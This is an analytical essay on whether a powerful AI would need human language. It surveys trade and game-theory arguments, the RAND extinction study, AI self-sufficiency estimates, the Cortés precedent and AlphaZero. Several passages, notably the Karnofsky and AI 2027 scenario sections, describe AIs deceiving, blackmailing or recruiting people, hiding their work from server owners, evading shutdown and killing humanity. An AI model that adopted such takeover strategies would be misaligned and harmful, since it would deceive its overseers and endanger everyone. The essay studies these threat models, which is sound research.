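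Jilk limited his claim in several ways. He argued only that a machine needs language to use human knowledge, not to understand the world or act in it. He did not apply the argument to a superintelligence that people build directly, since they would already have done the work of improving it. He could not rule out a "prodigious shortcut" that would let a machine learn what it needed quickly without human concepts, though he knew of no evidence for one and thought that people could exploit the gaps in what such a machine knew. The language faculty might also be only a module that the rest of the machine consults and sometimes ignores.

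Both halves of Jilk's argument could fail to apply to a weapon-like AI that people had made powerful enough to kill everybody at once, because it would not need to build a successor first and nobody would have time to interfere. The argument is much stronger for a machine that starts out weak, has to improve itself for months or years, and could fail if people noticed.

### Whether intelligence itself needs language

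William Rapaport (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, replied to the AI researcher Itamar Arel, who had argued that a machine driven by rewards would get used to each reward, always seek more, and inevitably endanger humanity. Rapaport pointed out that people also try to increase their own wellbeing and have found ways to limit the damage. He held that no machine would count as generally intelligent unless it could reason consciously and use and understand language, "presumably, our language". If people could reason with it in that language, they could hope to negotiate with it instead of competing.

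Most of the dispute is about the claim qualified by "presumably." A general intelligence might need some system of symbols to think with, but it could invent its own. Rapaport wanted the language to be ours so that people and the machine could communicate. That is a good reason for the builders to teach the machine our language, but not obviously a reason for the machine to learn it. A shared language would make negotiation possible, but the machine would have a reason to negotiate only if it wanted something that people could give or withhold.

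*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) gives a better reason a machine might choose a human language. It describes vocabulary as a compressed store of ideas worked out over many generations. Almost anyone can learn number words, for example, though very few people could invent them. People without them struggle to represent exact quantities, even in a society where everyone else counts. Every language contains thousands of such abstractions, which are much easier to learn than to reinvent.

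Some of their evidence comes from people with little or no access to language. Deaf children who never encounter a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what other people believe. Adults who lose language after a stroke do worse on some reasoning tests that contain no words, and may find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour, but they show no pronounced loss in understanding other minds. Lupyan and his co-authors suggested that language might help people develop that ability, which they can then use without language. If the same were true of machines, a machine could learn about people from their books and then predict their behaviour without saying a word.

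Fedorenko and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from studies of brain activity that language serves communication and that thought is independent of it. A network of brain areas responds when people read or hear sentences, but not when they do arithmetic or work out what others are thinking. Lupyan and colleagues replied that a skill can come to occupy its own part of the brain and still have shaped the rest. They said the most direct test in machines would be to compare neural networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They predicted that the networks without language would do poorly at analogies and at understanding other minds, but they reported no such comparison. Some systems have excelled at games like Go without human examples, though a game has far fewer concepts to discover than the world does.

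None of this shows that a machine needs language. A machine with enormous memory might reinvent the abstractions with little effort instead of learning them. But learning them would probably take even less effort, and a machine in no hurry would lose almost nothing by spending a week on it.

The success of language models has also made reading look easier than Jilk expected. He held that meanings develop through perception and movement, so a machine would have to learn about the world directly before it could understand a text. Lupyan and his co-authors pointed to evidence that language models pick up perceptual relationships and causal links from text. A machine that learned to read would therefore learn more from texts than Jilk supposed, even if it had never perceived the things they describe.

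### Knowledge without words, and reading without speaking

People also store knowledge in forms that contain little or no human language. A telescope records the brightness of stars as numbers, a genetic database stores DNA sequences as strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and a computer program runs the same way whether or not anyone has read its comments. A machine could learn what the program does by running it, and could measure the speed of light with its own instruments. Science produces vast amounts of data in these forms, and a machine might find patterns in it that no person has described.

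But data are often ambiguous without their labels. Suppose a machine finds a column of numbers between 36 and 41. They could be body temperatures in degrees Celsius or European shoe sizes. A very capable machine might work out which from the neighbouring columns, but reading the heading would be quicker. The same applies to millions of files whose authors explained in a sentence or two how they took the measurements and which ones went wrong. So a machine with data and code would need human language less, but would still have some use for it.

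A more serious difficulty for anyone who hopes for conversation is that a machine could understand human languages without ever talking to people. The Allies learned a great deal from Enigma messages without answering them. A machine could likewise read every published book and listen to telephone calls without addressing anyone. This would satisfy both halves of Jilk's argument, since the machine could use human knowledge and find out what people were planning. It might prefer silence, because answering would reveal that it was listening.

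Some knowledge would still be missing because people had never written it down. A technician, for example, may know from experience which noise means that a piece of equipment is about to break. Asking would be the obvious way for the AI to find out, although it could also monitor the equipment with a microphone until it made the noise. The AI would therefore have some reason to speak with people while it depended on equipment they understood better, but not after it had learned enough about the equipment or replaced it. Reading could remain useful for longer, but it too would become less and less useful once the AI had read everything and was making discoveries faster than people ever had.

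### Why people don't trade with ants

People who hope that a powerful AI would trade with humanity often hear that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thought this reply was wrong about the ants. She listed many services people would gladly trade with ants for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, spying, and leaving the kitchen when asked. People can kill ants and take their crumbs, but they can't get most of these services by force.

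Grace also estimated a daily wage for ants that clean floors. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar. She raised this to $5 because foraging ants usually collect more than they eat and might want compensation for giving it up. To estimate their output, she supposed that a colony of meat ants takes three weeks to strip the carcass of a 1.5 kg bandicoot, a small Australian marsupial, which is about 70 g a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50 g bread roll, so the colony could clean the floor for $5 a day. Light cleaning by people in the United States costs around $35 an hour. These figures are all rough, but even at six times the estimated wage, a day of the ants' work would cost less than one hour of human cleaning.

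According to Grace, people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want done or that they would pay for it. Even a simple offer, such as a plate of honey in the garden for every ant that leaves the house now, would benefit both sides. An AI could make offers like this to people, who could understand them without grasping its most advanced ideas. Grace assumed that the AI could talk. If it couldn't, it would be like a householder who kills ants because she can't ask them to leave, except that people have languages the AI could learn.

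Grace conceded that people might eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to people, because an AI might one day do everything that people can, while ants can do many things that people can't. She did not think this had to happen as soon as AI became very powerful, and she expected people might keep some niche uses for a while.

One commenter on Grace's essay argued that what ants mainly lack is flexible thought, not language. They have the bodies for most of the jobs on her list, but they can't understand an unfamiliar task or organise themselves to carry it out. People do get work from insects when it is close to what the insects would do anyway, as when bees make honey. According to Grace, farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400, which required no shared language. If flexible thought is what matters, people might one day seem as hopeless to a superintelligence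 as ants seem to us, even if they understood every word it said.

Another commenter thought that many of the jobs would need only about as much understanding as a dog has, a standard that people easily meet. This is a fair answer for simple jobs, but a dog learns through training, without agreeing to terms. An AI could also control people through rewards and punishments, which would take far fewer words than negotiating with them.

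### Whether people would be the best means

Grace's argument depends on people being useful, but it doesn't show that they would be more useful than whatever an AI could replace them with. Yudkowsky and Soares made this objection in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagined an AI that loves symmetry. It would have some use for people, who are fairly symmetrical and make many car wheels, but it could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical or build factories that made symmetrical objects faster. If only human bodies could satisfy its taste, it could clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the copies using few resources.

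They compared this to how people treat farm animals. People have no more efficient way to get eggs than from hens, so they keep hens, often in terrible conditions. Wanting eggs gives them no reason to make the hens happy. Several companies are trying to make beef without cattle, and if they succeed there will probably be far fewer cows.

Yudkowsky and Soares applied the same reasoning to an AI that values the kind of truths people tend to express. It could produce more of them without keeping people around to talk to. Such an AI might know English perfectly and keep producing English sentences forever with nobody left to read them. A final goal that involves human language would therefore make the AI learn the language, but it wouldn't guarantee that the AI would talk with people.

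This objection is most convincing when the AI can rearrange matter more or less as it likes. In the example, people still use hens for now. Similarly, an early AI that needs a chip factory next month can't wait until it has designed something better than the people who run it.

In a partial response to Grace, Soares argued that an AI would take people apart instead of trading with them once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He added this to his earlier reasons for expecting the worst, including the danger that people might build a rival. He also argued that an indifferent AI would not ignore the Earth just because the Sun has much more energy, since it could use both. It would use the Earth's plants and animals as fuel if they contained more energy than it took to collect them.

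An AI might be more interested in talking to people if they could build a rival, since it could try to persuade them not to. It would probably lose that interest once it could easily remove them and didn't need them for anything else.

### Comparative advantage

The economic theory of comparative advantage seems to offer people more protection than this. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least other work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while the AI needs only 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, they use 10,000 joules to get what would have taken them 20,000 to make. The AI uses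 10 joules to make the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20.

Whether trade benefits both sides depends on what each gives up to make a good. The person gives up one hamburger to make a video and the AI gives up four, so both benefit if the AI trades the person between one and four hamburgers for a video. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies this to radiology. An AI might be able to do the parts of a radiologist's job that require judgement about the patient, but the same computing power could diagnose thousands of other scans, so it may be more efficient to leave those parts to the radiologist. The article acknowledges that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides share the gains.

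The hamburger example also shows the main objection, which is that the AI could gain more by taking a person's resources than by trading. The trade saves it 10 joules, but if it could take the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 cat videos with them. Yudkowsky gives historical examples in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Comparative advantage did not guarantee that Europeans would gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, and horses were still sent to the glue factory after people had cars.

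When the gain from a trade is small, arranging the trade can also take more energy than it saves. The AI saves 10 joules by buying the video, but it has to say what it wants, wait for a person to make it, and check that there is a cat in it. If that takes more than 10 joules, the AI would do better to make the video itself. Learning the language also takes energy, but the AI has to do it only once for millions of trades, while it has to repeat the other steps for each one.

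*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that you don't have to pay people for their work if you can force them to do it or take what they own. A machine could seize land and fuel without speaking to anyone, but to force people to work it would have to tell them what to do, and it might need to understand their excuses. Slavery would therefore give an AI a reason to learn a language, even though the slaves would gain nothing.

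### Contracts and the price of an attack

Trade can keep the peace only if it is worth more to each side than attacking the other. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, examined this with a game between humans and AIs whose goals conflict. Each side can either attack, trying to permanently disempower or destroy the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. They assumed that attacks destroy some of the world's value, that two attacks destroy more than one, and that attacking is better than only defending. The numbers in the game are illustrative.

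| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides' payoffs total 6,000 if both stay peaceful and 2,000 if both attack. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and end up worse off than if both had stayed peaceful, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

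Talking does not prevent war, because each side would gain by promising peace and then attacking. Giving the AIs a legal right not to be deleted might help a little. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans go on exploiting the AIs but treat them better, so that an obedient AI gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans get 3,500. But this depends on the exact numbers. The AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, so if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, there is too little to share. The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep a promise that required them to give up so much.

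Salib and Goldstein proposed giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. In their example of an ordinary sale, a buyer and a seller get 3 each if both keep their word. One who cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0, so neither can safely go first. If a court enforces the contract, the cheater and the partner get 2 each instead, so cheating brings less than the 3 from keeping one's word. A contract not to destroy the other side would not work, because after a breach there might be no court left to sue in. But humans and AIs could make many small trades, such as human-provided computing power for a new vaccine. In the long run, the gains could exceed whatever either side could seize by attacking.

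If they are right, an AI that starts without a human language has a strong reason to learn one. It could place a standard order through a computer interface without conversation, as programs already do, but a contract for a new vaccine is harder to reduce to a form. The parties have to agree on the disease, what counts as success, and what happens if the vaccine is late. A court also has to be able to work out what they meant.

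However, Salib and Goldstein limited their argument to AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side. They set aside systems that could reliably overpower humanity, because these might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking. They thought comparative advantage might keep even some superintelligent systems out of this group.

A small change to the payoffs shows why an easy victory makes such a difference. If the AIs could seize the whole 6,000 while destroying only 10 of it, and humans could do nothing to stop them, the AIs would get 5,990 from war and 3,000 from peace. This would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, because the AIs would prefer war to peace, and a court could not help them reach an outcome they didn't want. Trade would have to bring them almost 3,000 more for them to prefer peace, which it couldn't do if people had little to sell.

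Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, worked out how much an AI that doesn't care about people would leave them. Treat all resources as 1, and let *x* be the share that people get. While people cooperate, the AI produces in proportion to the share it keeps, which is 1 − *x*. If the two sides break off relations, it takes everything but loses people's help, so it produces only a fraction θ of what it could have made with that help. People can also do damage worth a fraction γ. The AI therefore prefers to cooperate only if

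1 − *x* > θ − γ, which means *x* < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose that people need 20% of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and that they can keep doing the work the AI wants on that share. If the AI would be 70% as productive without them and they can't damage it, it would be willing to give up as much as 30%, which is more than they need. If it would be 95% as productive, it would give up at most 5%, and people would need to be able to destroy more than 15% of its output to make giving them 20% worthwhile. If it needs no help and they can't damage it, it gains by taking everything.

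The AI's overall ability cancels out of this inequality, because it increases both what the AI makes with people and what it makes without them. The result depends directly on whether the AI needs people and how badly they could hurt it. Ability still has an indirect effect, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output. Mohseni also assumed that more capable AIs would become more independent, which the model does not prove. Comparative advantage means that θ is below 1, but people are safe only if their contribution is worth more than the share they need.

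People may gain little even from a worthwhile contribution, because an AI with enough bargaining power would give them only enough to keep them working. If several groups could supply the same thing, the AI could make them compete until none got more than it would have had without a deal. A group that alone controlled something essential, such as the supply of advanced chips, could hold out for more. An AI that depended on such a group would have good reason to learn its language, but might have no commercial reason to learn Kalamang.

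## Scenario studies and history: how long a stronger party needs the weaker

The argument that a powerful AI wouldn't bother learning human languages assumes that it would not need chip makers or anyone else for long, because it could soon kill or replace them. How soon depends largely on practical matters, such as how many people live on remote islands and who repairs the power lines.

### Whether an AI could kill everyone

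In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried. Killing almost everyone did not count, because a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

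The team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the climate. They concluded that nuclear weapons would most likely leave survivors, because people are too numerous and spread out. Disease could come much closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable if the AI could get enough of them made without anyone stopping it. Vermeer thought all of this would be immensely difficult and none of it could happen by accident, but he did not rule it out.

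According to the RAND team, an AI could wipe out humanity only if it had four things: extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that could cause it, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions from them, and the ability to keep operating without people. It would need the last because it would still have to find survivors after society had begun to collapse. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's prediction that the infrastructure AI now runs on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

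If persuasion is necessary, that weakens the argument against learning a language, because any machine that could eliminate humanity would already have had a use for one. But RAND's requirement covers deception as well as persuasion, and some deception needs no words. In the nuclear scenario, an AI might mislead officials with either alarming messages or false technical data. RAND also based the requirement on three methods that use familiar kinds of weapons, laboratories and factories, unlike Yudkowsky's plan with the proteins. RAND's work makes quick elimination look much harder than shooting a few people guarding a banana, but it can't rule out methods the team didn't examine.

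### Taking control first

Critics at an organisation that studies extinction risk made a similar point about RAND's choice of methods. They also argued that an AI would not have to kill everybody to win. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI might likewise show enough force to make resistance look pointless. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method, and it might have billions of years to do so.

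This is a good reply to anyone reassured by RAND's conclusion, since control is much easier to achieve than extinction. But it doesn't support the argument that an AI would not bother with language. The critics suggested that an AI in control could order one part of the population to kill another, or get a small group to build weapons on a false pretext. People would have to understand the order or believe the pretext. Surrender also requires language, because one side has to demand it, the other has to accept, and somebody has to tell the soldiers to stop shooting. If the AI doesn't need to kill people quickly, it may go on giving them orders for a long time.

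A powerful AI might need very little human language. It could pass orders through a few human collaborators, or confine people without telling them anything, as farmers do with cattle. But confinement only stops people from interfering and won't get them to do work the AI needs, such as repairing an electrical transformer.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report concludes that no AI can take control in this way yet, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI systems would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* nevertheless calls such a loss of control increasingly plausible. It lists deception, self-preservation and self-copying by advanced models among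 the warning signs.

### What people do for machines

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has proposed a way to define when AI would stop depending on humans. In January 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she described a "self-sufficient" AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

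Today's systems are far from this. People run the power stations and repair the buildings that house the computers. They mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and transport everything between sites. Robots would have to do all of this just to keep the AI population growing. Over longer periods, they would also have to replace materials that ran out, deal with the heat and pollution from their industry, and protect the power grid from solar storms.

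Cotra pointed out that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would also end themselves. This applies to an AI whose goal is to keep running or to keep making something. An AI whose only goal was to kill everyone might not need to survive afterwards, although it would still have to last until it had finished.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guessed that machines now depend on tens of millions of people, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, agreed. Lee stressed how scattered the work is. Someone has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, and someone else has to be at a particular mine in Chile when a robot there can't do the last 1% of the job. An AI directing these people itself would need several languages, unless it could find bilingual foremen.

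Lee also thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the chip factories running again. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things that aren't in the textbooks, such as which settings prevent a problem with a particular machine. Cotra replied that AI might already have this knowledge by the time the workers were gone, because companies would profit from training it to do their jobs. A sufficiently capable AI could also read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Learning either way would be easier for an AI that understood language.

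Machines may need fewer people, or less skilled ones, well before they need none. Cotra imagined workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces through which an AI told them what to do. They would need no expertise, because the AI would supply it. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it. He also expected the arrangement to require tens of millions of workers, not the thousand Cotra had suggested.

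Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, likewise put human labour directed by AI at the start of an "industrial explosion", a period of extremely fast growth in physical production. Self-replicating machines come next, followed by manufacturing that places individual atoms. If they are right about the order, AI will for a time have more use for language than it does now. Arrows on smart glasses could replace some instructions, but workers would still need a way to tell the AI about problems such as a missing ladder.

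Cotra wanted researchers to track how many people AI needs, because the number affects how a takeover could happen. An AI that needs millions of people has to keep much of society working, while one that needs only a few hundred might get by with people it had threatened and others who had joined it willingly. It would then need only the languages those people spoke.

### How long the dependence might last

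Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee put the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

The two disagreed mainly about robots. Cotra thought humanoid robots were not very useful yet because their software wasn't good enough, so better AI could quickly make existing bodies more useful. Lee thought the bodies were also far behind, especially the hands, and that cost and repairs would delay widespread use even after somebody had built a good prototype. Six years earlier, he had written about wheeled robots that delivered lunch at a university in Virginia. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon, but that still hasn't happened, although the company has grown a great deal.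 Lee expected it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot with all of a person's physical abilities to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones.

An example with made-up numbers shows why Lee worried about durability. Suppose an AI needs 30 million working robots to replace the people it depends on. Factories make 10,000 this year, and production doubles every year. If the robots never wear out, the AI will have enough in the twelfth year. If each robot lasts one year, it will have enough in the thirteenth. If each lasts only a week, about one fifty-second of a year's production will be working at any time, and the AI won't have enough until the nineteenth. If production doubled every six months and the robots never wore out, the wait would be about six and a half years.

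Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast production could grow once AI could do all the cognitive work that people do. He used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and assumed no further advances in technology. A fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, because it could keep using its output to build more factories and robot workers. Today, about four-fifths of output goes to consumption, partly because nobody would be available to staff more factories if they were built.

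Reaching that point would take longer. The world has few robots that can work without supervision, and the tools for making more are scarce. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. He thought it plausible that more people would work in factories during the boom. His timeline starts only when the necessary AI exists, and he didn't predict whether that would be closer to 2030 or 2050.

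Binder was not very worried that tasks robots couldn't do would limit growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost their other tasks could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before there was a shortage of workers. But that larger economy would still stop if everybody died, so an AI running it would have good reason to keep communicating with the remaining workers.

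Cotra thought superintelligent systems might find a much shorter route by designing tiny, partly biological machines that could copy themselves, which would make mines and chip factories unnecessary. Lee expected this to take decades even if it was possible. But in Cotra's version, the AI starts in a data centre and directs people and robots in a laboratory, so it would probably still need to talk to people at first.

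These estimates range from a few years to never, and none has a firm basis. But nobody in the debate expected an AI that depends on people as much as today's AIs do to stop needing them within the week or so it might spend learning a language. The argument against learning is stronger if the AI arrives late. Companies may automate mines, power stations and chip factories for profit. Ajeya Cotra has described a later stage in which people are worse than useless at any physical task and every country relies entirely on an automated military. An AI that first became powerful in that world might never depend on people at all. It would still have to gain control of the machines from whoever was running them, but that might be another AI, and the two might not need English to reach an agreement.

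### When the talking stops in takeover stories

Several writers have written detailed scenarios of how an AI might get through the period of dependence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky set superintelligence aside and imagined AIs about as capable as people who work from home. He estimated that the computers used to train the first of these AIs could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. For the sake of the story, he assumed that all the AIs wanted to overthrow humanity.

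The AIs begin by doing their jobs and waiting, since people could still attack the buildings that house their computers. Then they try to establish a headquarters that nobody can shut down. They deceive, threaten or blackmail people into helping them, or make genuine promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. These allies rent servers and acquire property in their own names, so the authorities find it hard to tell what is going on. Alternatively, the AIs use a company's servers to prepare the attack while convincing the company that the servers are busy with its own work. They keep recruiting while they build robots and weapons, and they attack once they have enough.

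These AIs need to talk to people most while they are looking for somewhere safe. They would have less need once they had their own factories, but in Karnofsky's scenario they keep recruiting until they attack. If they kept their genuine promises, they would have to leave some people alive to benefit, and might keep talking to them.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, covers a longer relationship. In the "race" ending, one of two, the United States and China let their superintelligent systems help them negotiate. The systems make a deal with each other that looks like a peace agreement between the countries but serves goals neither country chose. A robot economy then expands until people are no longer necessary. By 2030 it needs the land they occupy, and the AI kills almost all of them with biological weapons. Until then, talking to people gives the AI time, political protection and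 permission to build.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI might need to communicate with people for only a few days, perhaps in a few emails, because the self-copying machines made in the beaker don't need a power grid. An AI that needs a robot economy to replace human industry has to talk to people for years. The three scenarios therefore differ mainly in what their writers expect to replace human industry.

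A story of this kind can show that a series of events is coherent and reveal a step that a shorter argument left out, such as who owns the land under the robot factory, but it can't show how likely the events are. *AI 2027* draws on trends, expert comments and wargames to work out each next step. That is more disciplined than making up a plot, but the story still depends on a judgment about how long the AI would find people useful. The AI speaks in all three stories, but this isn't independent confirmation that it would have to, because writers in this small field read one another's work and an AI that never says anything would be difficult to write about.

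Small changes in the setting can also alter what the AI needs. *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, whereas AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives that company two strong competitors only a month behind. An AI with close rivals can't assume it has years to build a robot economy without interference. It might try to win over politicians and company directors, who could decide which AI gets the next data centre, or it might make a deal with the rival AIs that excludes people.

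### Cortés and his interpreters

In the Spanish conquest of Mexico, a small group gained control of a much larger one that spoke a different language. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers and didn't speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs. Their capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later.

Cortés relied on two interpreters. Jerónimo de Aguilar, a Spaniard who had survived a shipwreck, had learned a Mayan language during years of captivity in Yucatán. Malintzin, an enslaved woman whom a defeated Mayan people gave to the Spaniards, spoke that language and Nahuatl. Aguilar translated Cortés's Spanish into Mayan, and Malintzin translated the Mayan into Nahuatl. After she learned Spanish, Cortés could do without Aguilar. With the interpreters' help, Cortés negotiated with the Aztec ruler and made alliances with the Aztecs' enemies and discontented subjects. These allies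 eventually made up perhaps 98% of his army.

Cortés needed to communicate in Nahuatl, but he relied on interpreters instead of learning it himself. An AI that had never learned a human language might similarly use a language model as an interpreter. This would be a problem for anyone who hoped that the need to communicate would make the AI understand people. It would also be risky for the AI, which couldn't easily check the translation.

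Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, compared Cortés with Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). He was arguing against the view that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. The three commanders had far less than that, but they could turn local people against one another and use them as soldiers. He warned that he wasn't a historian and that the cases didn't prove anything about AI. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he added that he had since read some history books and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

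Historians have reasons to be wary of the comparison. Much of the evidence comes from the conquerors, who had an interest in how the conquest was portrayed. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, an article in a student history journal, notes that the Spaniards presented their exploitation as a just war and infantilised the people they conquered. Such writers were unlikely to give their allies much credit. The people of Tlaxcala, a state that had long been at war with the Aztecs, had their own reasons for fighting and might have said that they were using Cortés. If so, the conquest was more a civil war that an outsider joined at the right moment than a case of a clever outsider manipulating the locals, though Cortés would still have needed interpreters to join it.

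Smallpox also helped the Spanish take Tenochtitlan. It reached the city in 1520 and killed a large part of the population before the final siege. Afonso had no such help in the Indian Ocean, which suggests that a small force didn't always need an epidemic, though he mostly took ports rather than whole empires.

Kokotajlo's examples are also all successes. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico eight years earlier, led about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. A few successes refute the claim that a weaker party can never win, but they don't show how often one wins.

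The years after the conquest are more relevant to how long a stronger party keeps talking to a weaker one. The Spaniards remained interested in Nahuatl after Tenochtitlan fell because they still needed people to supply food, silver and labour, to fight in new expeditions and to convert to Christianity. Friars learned the language, wrote grammars of it and preached in it. The conquest was also slow, and the last independent Mayan kingdom held out until 1697. Spanish rule was brutal, and continued communication did not protect the conquered people from it. But an AI might stop talking to humans much sooner if it could manufacture substitutes for their labour, which the Spaniards could not do.

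## Experiments with systems that learn without human language

Cortés needed interpreters because he couldn't take Tenochtitlan without local allies. A machine that could learn everything it needed by practising on its own might never need allies or interpreters. Researchers have trained many systems that start with no human language and no examples of human behaviour, mostly to play games, where the score measures how well a system is doing. These experiments help show when such a system picks up human habits anyway, and what happens when it doesn't.

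### Learning chess without people

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned to play chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It had the rules of each game but no human games to study, and it began by making random moves against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

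AlphaZero contains a neural network that takes in a position and produces a probability *p*(*a*) for each possible move *a*, together with a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The program uses these to explore possible continuations, which usually leads it to a better move than the network's first guess. When the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network to reduce

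(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*) + *c*‖θ‖²,

where π(*a*) measures how strongly the exploration favoured move *a*. The squared difference penalises a bad forecast, and the sum penalises the network for giving low probabilities to moves that the exploration favoured. The last term stops the network's internal numbers, θ, from growing too large. Developers train language models with the same kind of logarithmic penalty, but there the right answer is whatever a person wrote next. AlphaZero gets its right answers from its own exploration and the rules of the game.

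After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess program. Once fully trained, it played 100 games against Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It also won 90 out of 100 games against a champion shogi program. AlphaZero learned this quickly because 5,000 specialised processors generated practice games at the same time. One processor would have needed more than two years to do four hours' work. The skill was also narrow. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. Since such a network would need new training even for Go, it would certainly need it for English.

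AlphaZero rediscovered some human ideas. During training it frequently played each of the 12 most popular human chess openings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver described how AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program, learned Go by self-play. Over 40 days it discovered the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own. Top human players now study the new patterns.

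AlphaZero could discover a popular chess opening by practising alone, since anyone who studies chess hard enough might find a good opening. It could not discover what people call that opening, because the name is a convention, which works only because other people follow it. Human languages consist largely of conventions. For example, nothing about a dog makes "dog" a better name for it than "chien".

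### Opponents and partners

AlphaZero could ignore human conventions because whatever one chess player gains, the other loses. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for a machine's average result when it uses strategy *x* and its opponent uses strategy *y*. The best result the machine can guarantee is

*V* = max over *x* of (min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)).

A strategy that guarantees *V* does so against any opponent, from a beginner to a grandmaster, so the machine needs no information about who it is playing. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as is widely believed, a perfect player would not lose to anyone.

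*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives two small examples of how a human's mistakes can help or hurt an AI. In a competitive game, the AI picks the option that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, the AI picks the option that would earn both players 8 points if the human replied correctly, but the human makes a mistake and they get 1 point, the worst possible result. An AI that had expected the mistake would have chosen differently.

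*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) makes the same distinction. With enough computing power and memory, self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But if a cooperative game let agents say anything, an agent trained from scratch by self-play "would almost certainly not converge to using English."

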